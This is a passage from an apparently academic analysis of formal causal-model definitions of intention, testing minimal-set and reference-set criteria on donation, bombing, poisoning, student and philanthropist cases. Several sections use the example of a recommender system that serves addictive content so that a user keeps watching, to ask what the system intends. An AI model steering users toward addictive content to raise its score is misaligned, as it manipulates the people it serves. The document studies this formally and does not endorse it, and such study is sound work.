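| Case | Smallest sets of reasons sufficient for the act | Minimal sets under Definition 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Louis, 10% risk of jail | Either death | Both deaths together |
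| Louis, 30% risk of jail | Both deaths together | Either death |
| Alice, benefits of 1.2 | All three benefits | Any one benefit |
| Alice, benefits of 2 | Any two benefits | Any two benefits |
| Alice, benefits of 4 | Any one benefit | All three benefits |

As the proof above implies, the same outcomes appear in both columns, but they are grouped differently. When each of many outcomes is a sufficient reason for the agent to act, we have to guarantee all of them to stop the agent.

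We can also think of the benefits as voters. Each has as many votes as it is worth, and the act passes if it gets more than c votes. A pivotal outcome is a voter who would swing the result under some division of the votes, not necessarily the actual one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a way to grade how pivotal an outcome is, using a measure that Chockler and Halpern proposed for causes. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter became decisive. Each member of the majority has a degree of 1 in a 6–5 vote, because each is already decisive, and 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, because five others would have to switch sides first. Each of Alice's benefits has a degree of 1 when the benefits are worth 1.2, 1/2 when they are worth 2, and 1/3 when they are worth 4.

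In Halpern's definition of actual cause, the corresponding notion is being *part of a cause*. Suppose a causal model has a variable for the presence of each benefit, and the agent acts if the benefits present are worth more than c. The causes of the act are then the minimal sets of benefits whose absence would have prevented it, which are the minimal sets of Definition 4.4. A benefit is a cause by itself if its absence alone would have prevented the act, while a redundant benefit can only be part of a cause, as each rock is when Suzy's rock and Billy's rock hit the bottle together.

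### A free pen

Ward and colleagues say that the minimality clause ensures that an intended outcome is part of the real reason for the act. The clause excludes worthless side effects, but outcomes that are worth almost nothing can still count as intended.

Suppose Alice's donation still costs 3, helping people is worth 4 to her, the tax deduction is worth 2.95, and the charity sends her a free pen worth 0.1. Helping people is by itself enough reason to donate. The deduction alone is not quite enough, but the deduction and the pen together are worth 3.05, which is just enough. The pen is therefore pivotal, and Alice donates with the intention of getting a pen.

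We can check this against the definition. Donating is worth 7.05 − 3 = 4.05. If Alice could help people without donating, keeping the money would be worth 4, so she would still donate. If she could also have the pen without donating, keeping the money would be worth 4.1, so she would keep it. Helping people and having the pen therefore form a minimal set.

If the tax deduction rises from 2.95 to 3.05, it becomes enough reason to donate by itself, and adding the pen no longer makes any insufficient set of reasons sufficient. Helping people and the deduction then form the only minimal set, so Alice no longer intends to get the pen. Yet she values the pen exactly as much as before, and helping people is enough reason for her to donate in both cases.

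With these three benefits, the pen counts as intended if the deduction is worth more than 2.9 and at most 3. This range is only as wide as the pen's value, but the problem may not be rare, because the total value of any combination of other benefits can fall within the range, and n other benefits can form 2ⁿ combinations. Suppose the deduction is worth 3.05 and Alice also gets two further benefits, worth 1.6 and 1.35. These two add up to 2.95, so the pen is pivotal again. The more reasons an agent has, the more likely it is that some combination of them falls just short of the cost.

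Weigand (2019) raises a similar worry about legal causation in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objecting that courts that look for causal sets may find that a defendant caused a harm when the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The pen is neither necessary nor sufficient for the donation. But the same is true of each of Alice's three benefits when they are worth 2 each, and it seems right to say that she intends those. If we required every intended outcome to be necessary or sufficient, we would exclude these benefits as well as the pen.

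Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't help either. With the deduction at 2.95, we would need to remove only one other reason to make the pen, the deduction or helping people decisive. All three reasons therefore get a degree of 1/2, although helping people is worth forty times as much as the pen.

Definition 4.4 fits neither the view that every welcome outcome is intended nor the view that trivial ones never are. One could accept the first result, since Alice likes the pen and getting it may be a very small part of why she donates. But then it should still be a small part when the deduction is worth 3.05.

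Ashton suggests another way to handle redundant reasons, which is to group together outcomes that have the same causes and utilities of the same sign. If a plane owner has two insurance policies and would plant the bomb for either payout, the two payouts become one outcome, which passes the simple test. With Alice's donation, the pen, helping people and the deduction form a single group, whatever each is worth. This removes the instability by counting every welcome outcome of the act as intended, but we can no longer ask about one member of the group without the others.

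### Intending each outcome and intending all of them

Definition 4.4 applies to sets of variables as well as to single ones. An agent who intends a set also intends each member, because any minimal set that contains the whole set also contains each of its members. But an agent can intend each member without intending the set. When Alice's benefits are worth 1.2 each, every minimal set contains only one benefit, so she intends to help people and intends to get the deduction, but does not intend the two together.

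This is odd, since she wants both and brings about both by one act. It also affects Ward and colleagues' original example, in which no benefit alone is enough to motivate Alice. If the benefits' values add up, guaranteeing any two would remove her motive, since only one would be left to gain, so no minimal set can contain all three. Ward and colleagues say that helping people, seeming good and the tax deduction "are all intended". With equal benefits, this is true of each one separately, but by their Definition 2 she does not intend the set of all three.

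Louis's risk of jail affects what he intends in the same way. At a 10% risk, he intends the pair of deaths. At a 30% risk, he intends Rufus's death and he intends Sibella's death, but he does not intend the pair, because either death alone removes his motive.

Hank's case has the same structure if we give each of the five people a separate variable. Each life saved counts as 1, the death on the side track as −1, and throwing the switch as a very small negative number. If four of the five were going to survive anyway, throwing the switch would save only one person and kill another, so Hank would leave it alone. If three were going to survive, he would still throw it. The minimal sets are therefore the groups of four. Hank intends to save each person, and he intends to save any four of them, but he does not intend to save all five. When the model has one variable for the whole group, he does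 intend to save all five.

The simplest remedy is to use minimal sets only to decide which single outcomes an agent intends, and to say that the agent intends several outcomes together whenever it intends each one. Alice, Louis and Hank then intend what we would expect. The minimal sets still show how an agent's reasons combine.

One might instead doubt that belonging to a minimal set is enough for an outcome to be intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call each of two simultaneous throws only part of a cause, but they say that Louis intends each death, not just that each is part of what he intends.

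Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, discusses the same choice for causes. If two vandals' rocks strike a window at once, an individualist says that each throw caused it to shatter, while a collectivist says that only the two throws together did. Schaffer defends individualism, partly by considering what we use the idea of a cause for. Knowing that one vandal threw a rock is enough to predict that the window will break and to explain why it did. If that vandal had thrown harder, the window would have broken more violently. And no judge would accept the other rock as grounds for denying that the vandal broke the window.

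Much of this also applies to Louis when the risk of jail is 10%. Knowing that he wants Rufus dead is enough to predict that he will plant the bomb and to explain why he does. If he stood trial for murdering Rufus, it would be no defence that he would have planted the bomb to kill Sibella anyway. So when reasons are overdetermined, it seems right to count each member of the minimal set as intended.

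Schaffer's argument gives less support for counting other redundant reasons as intended, because he discusses causes that would each have produced the effect alone. When Alice's benefits are worth 2 each, the tax deduction alone would not lead her to donate, so mentioning it does not fully explain why she did. We can still say that she intends the deduction, as we do when the benefits are worth 1.2 each and she needs all three. But our argument would then be that the deduction contributes to a sufficient set, which is also true of the pen.

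### The cost of searching

To apply Definition 4.4 directly, we have to search through sets of outcomes. Ten outcomes form 1,024 sets, and thirty form more than a billion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends an outcome is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class is one level above NP, the class of problems in which a correct "yes" is easy to check given the right hint, such as the solution to a puzzle. In Σ₂ᵖ, checking the hint can itself require ruling out a huge number of possibilities. Definition 4.4 has this form because it requires a set that removes the motive and contains no smaller set that also does.

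Questions about causes are similarly hard. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that deciding whether an act is part of a cause is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether a given set of facts is a whole cause is easier under Halpern's latest definition, because there is no need to search for the rest of the set. According to *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), that problem is complete for the class DP, whose problems combine one question in NP with another whose "no" answers are easy to check. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that a slight change to an earlier definition of cause had moved the problem into a different complexity class.

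The problem is easier when benefits add up, because the pivotal condition removes the need to check every smaller set. A suitable collection S is enough to verify a yes answer, so the problem is in NP. If all values are whole numbers and o is worth 1, then o is pivotal exactly when some of the other benefits add up to exactly c. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so the problem can still be hard, but only when the numbers are very large. With costs and benefits in the hundreds, a computer can build up a list of all the totals the other benefits can reach and check whether any falls in the right range.

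Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are also optimistic that the search is manageable in practice, because few outcomes usually matter to an agent's utility. If we therefore assume that no minimal set has more than some fixed number k of members, the time needed grows only as a polynomial of degree k in the number of variables. With thirty outcomes and sets of at most three, there are 4,525 sets to try. But Ward and colleagues say that, when testing real AI systems, checking every minimal set containing an outcome is infeasible in practice.

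Limiting the size of the sets is riskiest when reasons are heavily overdetermined. If an agent has ten reasons and each is sufficient alone, the only minimal set contains all ten, so a search limited to sets of at most three would find no intended outcomes. The pivotal condition settles this case immediately because each reason is sufficient without the others. If benefits add up and we know what each is worth, it is therefore better to look for a collection of reasons that becomes sufficient when the outcome is added than to search for minimal sets.

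## How the verdict depends on the alternatives and settings considered

Definition 4.4 compares the chosen act with the best alternative in the reference set. So far that set has contained only one act, because Alice could either donate or keep her money, and Louis could either plant his bomb or stay at home. Most agents have more than two options, and what they intend under the definition can change with the options we include.

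### A philanthropist with two programmes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who cares equally about schools and health clinics. Programme 1 would support 5 schools and 4 clinics, and programme 2 would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so he chooses programme 1.

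The table shows what the alternatives would be worth to him under various guarantees. A guarantee removes his motive if it brings an alternative up to 8.

| Guaranteed anyway | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains only doing nothing, guaranteeing either the schools or the clinics alone does not remove Daniel's motive, but guaranteeing both does, so he intends to support both. That is the answer Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want. If we add programme 2 to the reference set, guaranteeing the schools alone is enough, because programme 2 would then be worth 9. The schools and clinics together are no longer a minimal set, and no other minimal set contains the clinics, so Daniel intends to support the schools but not the clinics.

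In the row for the clinics, a guarantee lowers the value of programme 2 from 6 to 5 because it fixes an outcome at the value the chosen act would give it. Programme 2 would have supported 5 clinics, but the guarantee holds it to 4.

Adding an act to the reference set never stops a set of outcomes from removing the motive, because the set has to do so against only one act. But the new act may allow a smaller set to remove the motive. Any larger set that contains the smaller one is then no longer minimal, and outcomes that appeared only in the larger set no longer count as intended. This is why Daniel no longer counts as intending to support clinics once he has another option, even though he turned it down.

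The same thing happens when a man chooses between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, but one would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. The pay is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working itself −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, since its total is 7 and the other's is 6. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because he would stay home only if he could get both without working, which would be worth 8. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because the other job pays the same and guaranteeing the pay would not make it any better.

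Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept both answers. If everyone expected him to take the other job, they suggest, we can treat the money as a given. They don't work out the case where the reference set contains both alternatives, but it follows from the figures that he again intends only to impress his girlfriend, and so would be going to work without intending to earn a salary.

In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, someone can save George, or can save Tom and Jim but ruin a nice new pair of shoes. Each life is worth 10, ruining the shoes is worth −10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the agent counts as intending George's survival but not as intending to spare the shoes, because the shoes are safe either way. To show that the agent also intends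 to spare the shoes, they add the "moral" act of saving Tom and Jim to the set. If the shoes were sure to survive, that act would be worth 19, and the agent would choose it over saving George.

### Is the choice of reference set ad hoc?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise this objection themselves, and give several reasons for restricting the reference set. There may be too many possible acts to compare them all. People often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects them to do. The act that society considers moral may also belong in the set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner generally expect the set to contain the acts that are appropriate from various viewpoints, and they accept that people may disagree about which acts those are. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, finds the idea practical and intuitive, since in most cases we can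 compare acting with not acting.

However, these reasons do not settle the examples. A health official might consider programme 2 the appropriate choice because it supports more clinics. If we include it among the alternatives for that reason, Daniel no longer intends to support clinics under the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave out programme 2 but include the rescue of Tom and Jim, and in both cases the clearest reason is that this gives the answer they want.

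A stronger defence is that intention itself is relative to an alternative. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, argues for this using a variant of Anscombe's poisoning case. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben starts pumping, discovers a family inside and reluctantly continues. He doesn't seem to intend to kill the family, since he would be glad if they escaped, but he does seem to intend to kill them *rather than stop pumping*. Peet concludes that at least some intentions, and perhaps all, relate an agent to an action and an alternative, as preferences do.

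If that is right, the two verdicts about Daniel don't conflict, because the reference set is part of the question and differs between the two. He chose programme 1 rather than programme 2 for the sake of the schools, and he chose it rather than doing nothing for the sake of the schools and the clinics.

Peet's account supports only this general idea, not Definition 4.4. The family's death is a side effect, and guaranteeing it would not stop Ben from pumping, so under Definition 4.4 he does not intend it relative to any alternative in which he stops. We often say what someone intends without naming an alternative. Peet takes such a claim to mean that the agent ranks the action above all alternatives, or at least above those in some privileged set, such as the realistic or relevant ones. This brings back the problem of choosing a set.

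Peet also suggests that an agent's ranking depends on how finely the agent divides up the options. A busy person may consider only whether to do something, and may revise the intention when a new possibility comes to mind. We could therefore limit the reference set to the alternatives that the agent actually weighed. If Daniel first decided to give money away and then compared the two programmes, he made two comparisons, each with its own answer. The reference set would then be a fact about the agent, but one that isn't contained in the agent's probabilities and utilities.

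### Comparing with one alternative at a time

Ward and colleagues give their full definition of intention, Definition 6, for policies, which are rules for choosing an act based on what the agent observes. Under this definition, *some* alternative policy in the reference set must become as good as the chosen one when we guarantee certain outcomes, and no smaller guarantee can be enough. The wording leaves open whether a smaller guarantee must fail for that same alternative or for every alternative in the set. If it must fail for every alternative, Daniel again intends to support only the schools. If it must fail only for the same alternative, we can compare programme 1 with doing nothing and ignore programme 2, so he intends to support both.

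Ward and colleagues' appendix supports checking only the same alternative. It restates Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition as intention with respect to one alternative policy, and the proofs use the same phrase.

Ward and colleagues' main example also supports checking one alternative at a time. A recommender system chooses comedy, drama or addictive content for a user who is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches the preference, and the system gets a utility of 1 if the user watches. The system can therefore always get 1 by showing addictive content or by matching the preference. If we had to check every alternative, a system that shows addictive content would intend nothing, because matching the preference does just as well without any outcome being guaranteed. Yet Ward and colleagues say that this system intends the user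 to watch. We get that result if we compare it only with a worse policy, such as always showing comedy. The calculations below therefore check minimality against each alternative separately.

This reading gives the answers that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want in all three of their examples, even if the reference set contains every alternative. Daniel intends to support schools and clinics, the man with two job offers intends to earn money and impress his girlfriend, and the rescuer intends to save George and spare the shoes.

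But this interpretation can also imply too many intentions. Suppose someone spends the evening reading a book but could have stabbed a neighbour instead. The person values the pleasure of the book at 5 and the neighbour's life at 100, so reading is worth 105. Stabbing the neighbour would leave no time to read, so it is worth 0. If the neighbour were sure to survive, the stabbing would be worth 100. If the person were also sure to have the pleasure of the book, it would be worth 105, the same as reading. The pleasure and the neighbour's survival therefore form a minimal set, which implies that the person reads with the intention of keeping the neighbour alive.

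Comparing the action with all alternatives at once avoids this result. Sitting idle is worth 100, since the neighbour lives, and it would be worth 105 if the pleasure of reading were guaranteed. The pleasure is then a minimal set by itself, and the neighbour's survival is left out of it, as the clinics were.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with praise. If Bob could have shot Tom but does nothing, and Tom lives, Bob made a difference to Tom's survival. They think it would be strange to praise him for this, so they measure praise against a default act, which is usually doing nothing. Ashton's definition of direct intent has the same weakness, because an agent can meet its requirement of an aim by having had an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this with the example of someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, where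 the choice of act is good evidence of the aim. But the reader could have stabbed the neighbour, which would have made the neighbour's survival less likely, and we would not infer from this that the reader was aiming to keep the neighbour alive.

No definition can avoid both problems by using only the agent's probabilities, utilities and available acts. Suppose a grants officer can use a foundation's money to build a hospital and a playground, only the hospital, or nothing. The hospital is worth 100 to the officer and the playground 5, so the three options are worth 105, 100 and 0, the same as reading, sitting idle and stabbing the neighbour. The causal models also match, with the hospital in place of the neighbour's survival and the playground in place of the pleasure of reading. Yet an officer who builds both surely intends to build the hospital, while the reader does not intend the neighbour's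 survival.

The difference is that the hospital will not exist if the officer does nothing, whereas the neighbour will live if the reader does nothing. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, Definition 4.4 gives the right answer in both cases. A definition therefore needs some information about which alternatives matter, which is the best reply to the objection that reference sets are unnecessary.

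It doesn't follow that we should always compare an act with doing nothing. If someone reads to resist an urge to attack the neighbour, the attack is a real alternative, and it sounds right to say that keeping the neighbour alive is one of their reasons for reading. A reader with no such urge has no reason to consider attacking.

### From variables to outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's Definition 4.8 is the rule for particular outcomes that excluded the death of the surgeon's patient. It requires the intended value of a variable to have at least as high an expected utility as any other value the agent thinks the act could give that variable.

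This condition is strict when several results are good. Suppose an operation has a 30% chance of complete remission, a 60% chance of giving the patient ten more years and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The surgeon would gladly operate for the ten years alone, but under Definition 4.8 the surgeon intends only complete remission. Ashton calls the condition "quite extreme", since a good outcome may be enough for the agent.

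Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that we often speak of hopes when success is uncertain. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win $5,000,000, but we would not normally say the buyer intends to win it. They add that it may make sense to count all reasonably good outcomes for hopes, such as any prize over $10,000.

The law does not make the same distinction. Ashton cites an example by Alexander and Kessler in which an assassin shoots from so far away that a hit is very unlikely. If the bullet kills the victim, the assassin directly intended the death. Otherwise, as Ashton says, people could attempt long shots with impunity. Under this standard, an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely.

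Another objection Ward and colleagues raise to Definition 4.8 is that the best outcome may be one the agent can't influence. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system an even higher score than ordinary viewing, but the system can't make the user fall asleep. By Definition 4.8, the system still intends only the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, because this is the best value the variable can take.

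This objection assumes that a sleeping user's viewing is a separate value in the model. If the model records only whether the user watches, watching is the best value and the system intends it. But the system then intends watching whether the user is awake or asleep, because the conditions in Definition 4.8 are the same in every setting. In both models, the system intends viewing that it did nothing to bring about.

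### Outcomes in particular settings

Ward and colleagues avoid this by asking what an agent intends in each setting. Their example is a spy who sends signals to enemy submarines to lead them into minefields. The spy intends the submarines to go east in settings where the minefield is in the east, and west in settings where it is in the west. Sometimes a submarine doesn't receive the signal and goes in a random direction. If it enters the minefield, the spy did not intend this, because the submarine would have gone there whatever the spy had done.

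To express this formally, they use a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its usual equation in place in the others. For each outcome Y in the guaranteed set, we choose a set of settings w. The condition for removing the motive becomes

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with each Y as under π, but only in the settings in its w),

where π is the agent's policy and π′ is the alternative. Both the set of outcomes and each set of settings must be minimal. The agent intends an outcome in a setting if that setting belongs to the minimal w for that outcome.

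If we leave out the sleeping user for now, the recommender's policy of always showing addictive content is worth 1. A policy of always showing comedy is worth 0.5, because the user watches only when they prefer comedy. Guaranteeing that the user also watches in the settings where they prefer drama raises the comedy policy's value to 1. Those settings make up the minimal set, so relative to this alternative the recommender intends only drama fans to watch. Relative to always showing drama, it intends only comedy fans to watch. Definition 6 requires only some alternative, so the recommender intends both.

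The sleeping user watches under every policy, so guaranteeing the viewing in that setting would change nothing. We can remove the setting from any w without affecting the comparison, so it never belongs to a minimal set. The system therefore doesn't intend the viewing. This also follows from a theorem linking intention to actual causation.

### When a likely setting crowds out a rare one

Minimal sets of settings can also exclude outcomes that the agent wants and brings about. Suppose someone poisons a bottle of wine because the death of its owner would be worth 10 to them. The poison costs 1. The owner will drink the wine either at dinner (95% chance) or at bedtime (5% chance). The poison will kill the owner in either case, and without it the owner will live.

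Poisoning the wine is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The table shows what leaving the wine alone would be worth if the death were guaranteed in some settings.

| Settings in which the death is guaranteed | Value of not poisoning the wine | Removes the motive? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime only | 0.5 | No | – |
| Dinner only | 9.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Dinner and bedtime | 10 | Yes | No |

The only minimal set contains dinner. If the owner drinks the wine at bedtime and dies, Definition 6 implies that the poisoner did not intend the death. Yet the poisoner values the death just as much at bedtime as at dinner, and the poison was certain to cause it.

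The definition's wording makes this hard to avoid. Under its minimality condition, no proper subsets of the outcomes "and any" set of settings may remove the motive. Ward and colleagues explain that every set of settings must be minimal, although the wording could be read as forbidding only shrinking the outcomes and settings at once. Without the requirement that every set of settings be minimal, the system would again intend the sleeping user to watch.

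The bedtime death fails the definition only because the agent has a likelier way to succeed. Its low probability alone would not rule it out. Suppose the distant assassin has a 1% chance of a hit, values killing the victim at 1,000, and loses 1 by taking the shot. Shooting then has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9. If the victim were going to die anyway in exactly the settings where the bullet would hit, not shooting would be worth 10. The assassin therefore intends the death, which fits Ward and colleagues' claim that an agent can intend an outcome with any nonzero probability.

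This is because settings work like the benefits of Alice's donation. The death at dinner contributes 9.5 to the expected value of the poisoning, and the death at bedtime contributes 0.5. If the poison costs 1, the bedtime contribution is not pivotal, because the dinner contribution exceeds the cost by itself and the bedtime contribution does not. If the poison cost less than 0.5, taking away the death at dinner would no longer be enough to remove the motive, and the poisoner would intend the death in both settings.

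The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the settings. Suppose the owner is equally likely to sit next to any of 19 guests at dinner, and the model records which one, although the seating has no effect on the poison, the death or what the poisoner wants. There are now 20 settings, each with a probability of 5% and a contribution of 0.5. Leaving the wine alone is worth at least 9 if the death is guaranteed in any 18 of them. Every setting therefore belongs to some minimal set, so the poisoner now intends the death at bedtime too.

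The original verdict is not rescued by saying that the poisoner acted for the sake of the death at dinner, because a 5% chance of a death at bedtime would not have made the poisoning worthwhile. None of the 20 settings would have made it worthwhile alone, yet Definition 6 counts the death as intended in all of them. A court would also not accept that the killing was unintentional because the victim drank the wine later than expected.

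A better reply uses a different alternative, in which the poisoner poisons only the owner's dinner glass, also at a cost of 1. That would be worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. If the death at bedtime were guaranteed, poisoning the glass would be worth 9, as much as poisoning the bottle. Bedtime is then a minimal set relative to this alternative, so the poisoner also intends the death at bedtime, for the same reason that the recommender intends both comedy and drama fans to watch. But this reply requires such an alternative to exist and to be in the reference set. A poisoner who could reach only the bottle has no such alternative, but we would not expect that to change what the poisoner intends.

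Lottery prizes raise the same difficulty. Suppose a ticket costs 2, a jackpot contributes 5 to its expected value and a prize of $10,000 contributes 0.1, so that buying the ticket is worth 3.1. If the buyer were guaranteed the jackpot in the setting where the ticket would win it, that alone would remove the motive for buying. By Definition 6, the buyer therefore does not intend to win the smaller prize, because it contributes too little. Definition 4.8 also excludes the smaller prize, because it is not the best outcome.

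A simpler definition would use minimal sets only to decide which variables the agent intends to affect, guaranteeing outcomes in every setting as Definition 4.4 does. The agent would then intend the outcome in each setting where the act gives such a variable a value the agent prefers to the one it would have had under the alternative. Under this definition, the poisoner intends the death at both dinner and bedtime, however many guests the model includes. The recommender does not intend the sleeping user to watch, because the user would have watched anyway, and the surgeon does not intend the patient's death, because it is no better than what would have happened without surgery. The lottery buyer intends to win any of the prizes, including the smallest.

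## When one wanted outcome brings about another

In most of the examples so far, the act produces each wanted outcome separately. Louis's bomb kills both Rufus and Sibella, and neither death causes the other. But people often want something both for itself and for what it leads to. Definition 4.4 counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a minimal set. In these cases, it can fail to count the later outcome as intended, however much the agent wants it.

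### A student who wants good grades and a job

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with an example that Sander Beckers, who works on causal models, suggested to them. A student can study for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. If she studies, she will get good grades, which are worth 10 to her, and the grades will get her a job, also worth 10. If she doesn't study, she will get neither. Studying is therefore worth 10 + 10 − 1 = 19, and either the grades or the job alone would be reason enough to study. Intuitively, she intends to get both.

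If we guarantee only the job, her grades would still be bad if she didn't study, so not studying is worth 10 and she still studies. If we guarantee the grades, she also gets the job, so not studying is worth 20 and she no longer has a motive to study. The grades are therefore a minimal set. Guaranteeing both the job and the grades also removes her motive, but the two together are not a minimal set because the grades are enough without the job. By Definition 4.4, she intends to get good grades but does not intend to get a job.

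Suppose instead that the employer hires anyone who attends the revision classes, whatever their grades. Guaranteeing the grades no longer gets her the job, so we have to guarantee both the grades and the job to remove her motive, and she intends both. She wants the same things as before and studying takes the same effort, so the two cases differ only in how she would get the job.

Let g be the value of the grades to the student, j the value of the job, and 1 the burden of studying. Studying is worth g + j − 1, and not studying is worth j if we guarantee the job. The guarantee removes her motive to study if j is at least g + j − 1, which is true exactly when g is at most 1. So the job counts as intended only if the value of the grades to her is no greater than the burden of studying.

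| Guaranteed without studying | Grades worth 0.5 (studying is worth 9.5) | Grades worth 10 (studying is worth 19) |
|---|---|---|
| The job | 10, minimal | 10 |
| The grades, which bring the job | 10.5, minimal | 20, minimal |
| Both | 10.5 | 20 |

The value of the job cancels out of the condition, so a student who values the job at 1,000 and the grades at 1.5 would count as studying with no intention of getting the job. If the value she places on the grades fell to 0.5, she would count as intending to get it. A harder exam would have the same effect. If the disutility of studying rose to 11, the student who values both at 10 would count as intending both.

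The simple guarantee test has the same threshold, so minimal sets are no improvement here. They help with Louis because we can guarantee Sibella's death without guaranteeing Rufus's, so Rufus's death can still make a difference to his choice. But guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job.

Ward and colleagues' Definition 6 gives the same result. The student's model has only one setting, so the only choice is whether to guarantee an outcome. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to remove her motive, but guaranteeing the job is not. The pair is not minimal because the grades suffice without the job.

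Grouping outcomes that have the same causes, as Ashton suggests, doesn't help either, because studying causes the grades and the grades cause the job. Ashton's restatement of the minimality clause, which doesn't involve dropping the outcome being tested, does count the job as intended, but it would also count the ink the student uses while revising.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) responds to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner on other points, proposing different conditions for causation and for what a responsible agent must believe. Under this account, agents are responsible for an outcome if they controlled the act, the act caused the outcome, and they believed they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. None of these conditions involves intention, so the student's reasons don't affect her responsibility. She is responsible for getting the job and for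 any side effect of studying that she foresaw and could have avoided.

### Adding a sense of accomplishment

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves propose adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the student gets from good grades. This repair works only if the 10 units of value belong to the feeling instead of the grades. If we guarantee the feeling and the job, but not the grades, not studying is worth 20. If we guarantee only one, it is worth 10. The feeling and the job are therefore a minimal set, so she intends to get the job. The grades are still a minimal set by themselves, since they bring both, so she intends to get good grades too.

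However, this works only if nearly all the value of the grades moves to the feeling. Suppose the feeling is worth 8 and the grades keep a value of 2. Studying is still worth 19, but with the feeling and the job guaranteed, not studying is worth only 18. We would have to guarantee the grades as well, and guaranteeing them alone is enough. So the job drops out again, and so does the feeling. The same happens whenever the grades keep a value of more than 1, the amount that studying itself subtracts.

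People can value an achievement for itself, so the remaining value need not come from some further effect that should have its own variable. A student might refuse a pill that would make her feel just as accomplished after failing the exam. To remove all value from her grades, we would need to add a variable for whatever is good about having them and suppose that she had this good without the grades, but it is hard to say what that would mean.

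The extra variable also changes the student's motive from wanting good grades to wanting a feeling that good grades produce. There is no reason why only a student with the second motive could intend to get a job.

### Holding the job fixed

Another possible repair is to change what a guarantee does. When we guarantee the grades, we could leave the job outcome as it would have been without studying, so that the student has good grades but no job. Not studying is then worth 10 with either outcome guaranteed and 20 with both. The two outcomes form a minimal set, so she intends both, and we don't need to add a feeling to the model.

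The supposition is odd, since good grades do lead to a job. Andreas and Günther's objection to holding facts fixed can also be raised against it. But its implications about means are a more serious problem.

Suppose the student cares about her grades only as a way to get the job. Studying is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If we guarantee the grades but withhold the job, not studying is worth 0, so she still has a motive to study. If we guarantee the job, not studying is worth 10, so she no longer has one. The job is therefore the only minimal set, and the grades have the same status as the newsletter Alice receives for her donation. The definition implies that the student studies to get the job, but not to get the grades that lead to it.

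This breaks the widely accepted principle that an agent who directly intends a result also directly intends any other results that must come about first. Ashton calls this means-end consistency. The philosophers Beddor and Goldstein, in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, argue for a similar principle, that it is irrational to intend an end without intending what one is certain is a necessary means to it. In their example, Carol intends to get drunk and believes she has to buy alcohol to do it. She can't rationally intend to get drunk without also intending to buy alcohol, but she need not intend to have a hangover, even if she is sure she will get one. They limit the principle to means that the agent believes are under their control, so someone who intends to run a marathon need not intend for oxygenated blood to enter their heart.

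The original definition and the repair fail on opposite sides of the same threshold:

| Value of the grades themselves | Intended under Definition 4.4 | Intended if we hold the job fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grades and job | Job only |
| 0.5 | Grades and job | Job only |
| 10 | Grades only | Grades and job |

Counting an outcome as intended if it passes either version gives the right answer in every row, but fails if we add a step between the grades and the job. Suppose good grades lead to an interview, which leads to the job, and the student doesn't value the interview for itself. The grades and the job are worth 10 each. Under the original definition, guaranteeing the interview brings the job but not the grades, so not studying is worth only 10 and she still studies. Any set that contains both the interview and the grades is not minimal. Under the version that holds later outcomes fixed,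 guaranteeing the interview adds no value. The combined test therefore implies that the student intends to get the grades and the job, but not the interview on which the job depends.

### Finding the ends before the means

The two versions fail because each uses one calculation to find both the agent's ends and the means to them. We could separate these tasks by first holding later outcomes fixed to find which outcomes motivate the agent by their own value. An outcome would then count as a means if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would bring about one of those ends without the act. Guaranteeing either the grades or the interview would bring about the job, so the student intends all three. She doesn't intend the used ink, because it brings about nothing she wants.

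Ashton makes the related suggestion that every intended outcome should be connected to the act by a path of intended outcomes. When a plane's owner plants a bomb on it for the insurance money, the explosion is on that path and the passengers' deaths are not. Ashton thinks that whether the owner intends the explosion under Definition 4.4 depends on the form of the utility function. But if the plane were going to explode anyway, the insurer would pay and the owner could go shopping instead of planting the bomb. The explosion is therefore a minimal set by itself, unless the owner cares what causes it. This is true whatever a payout for an intact plane would be worth.

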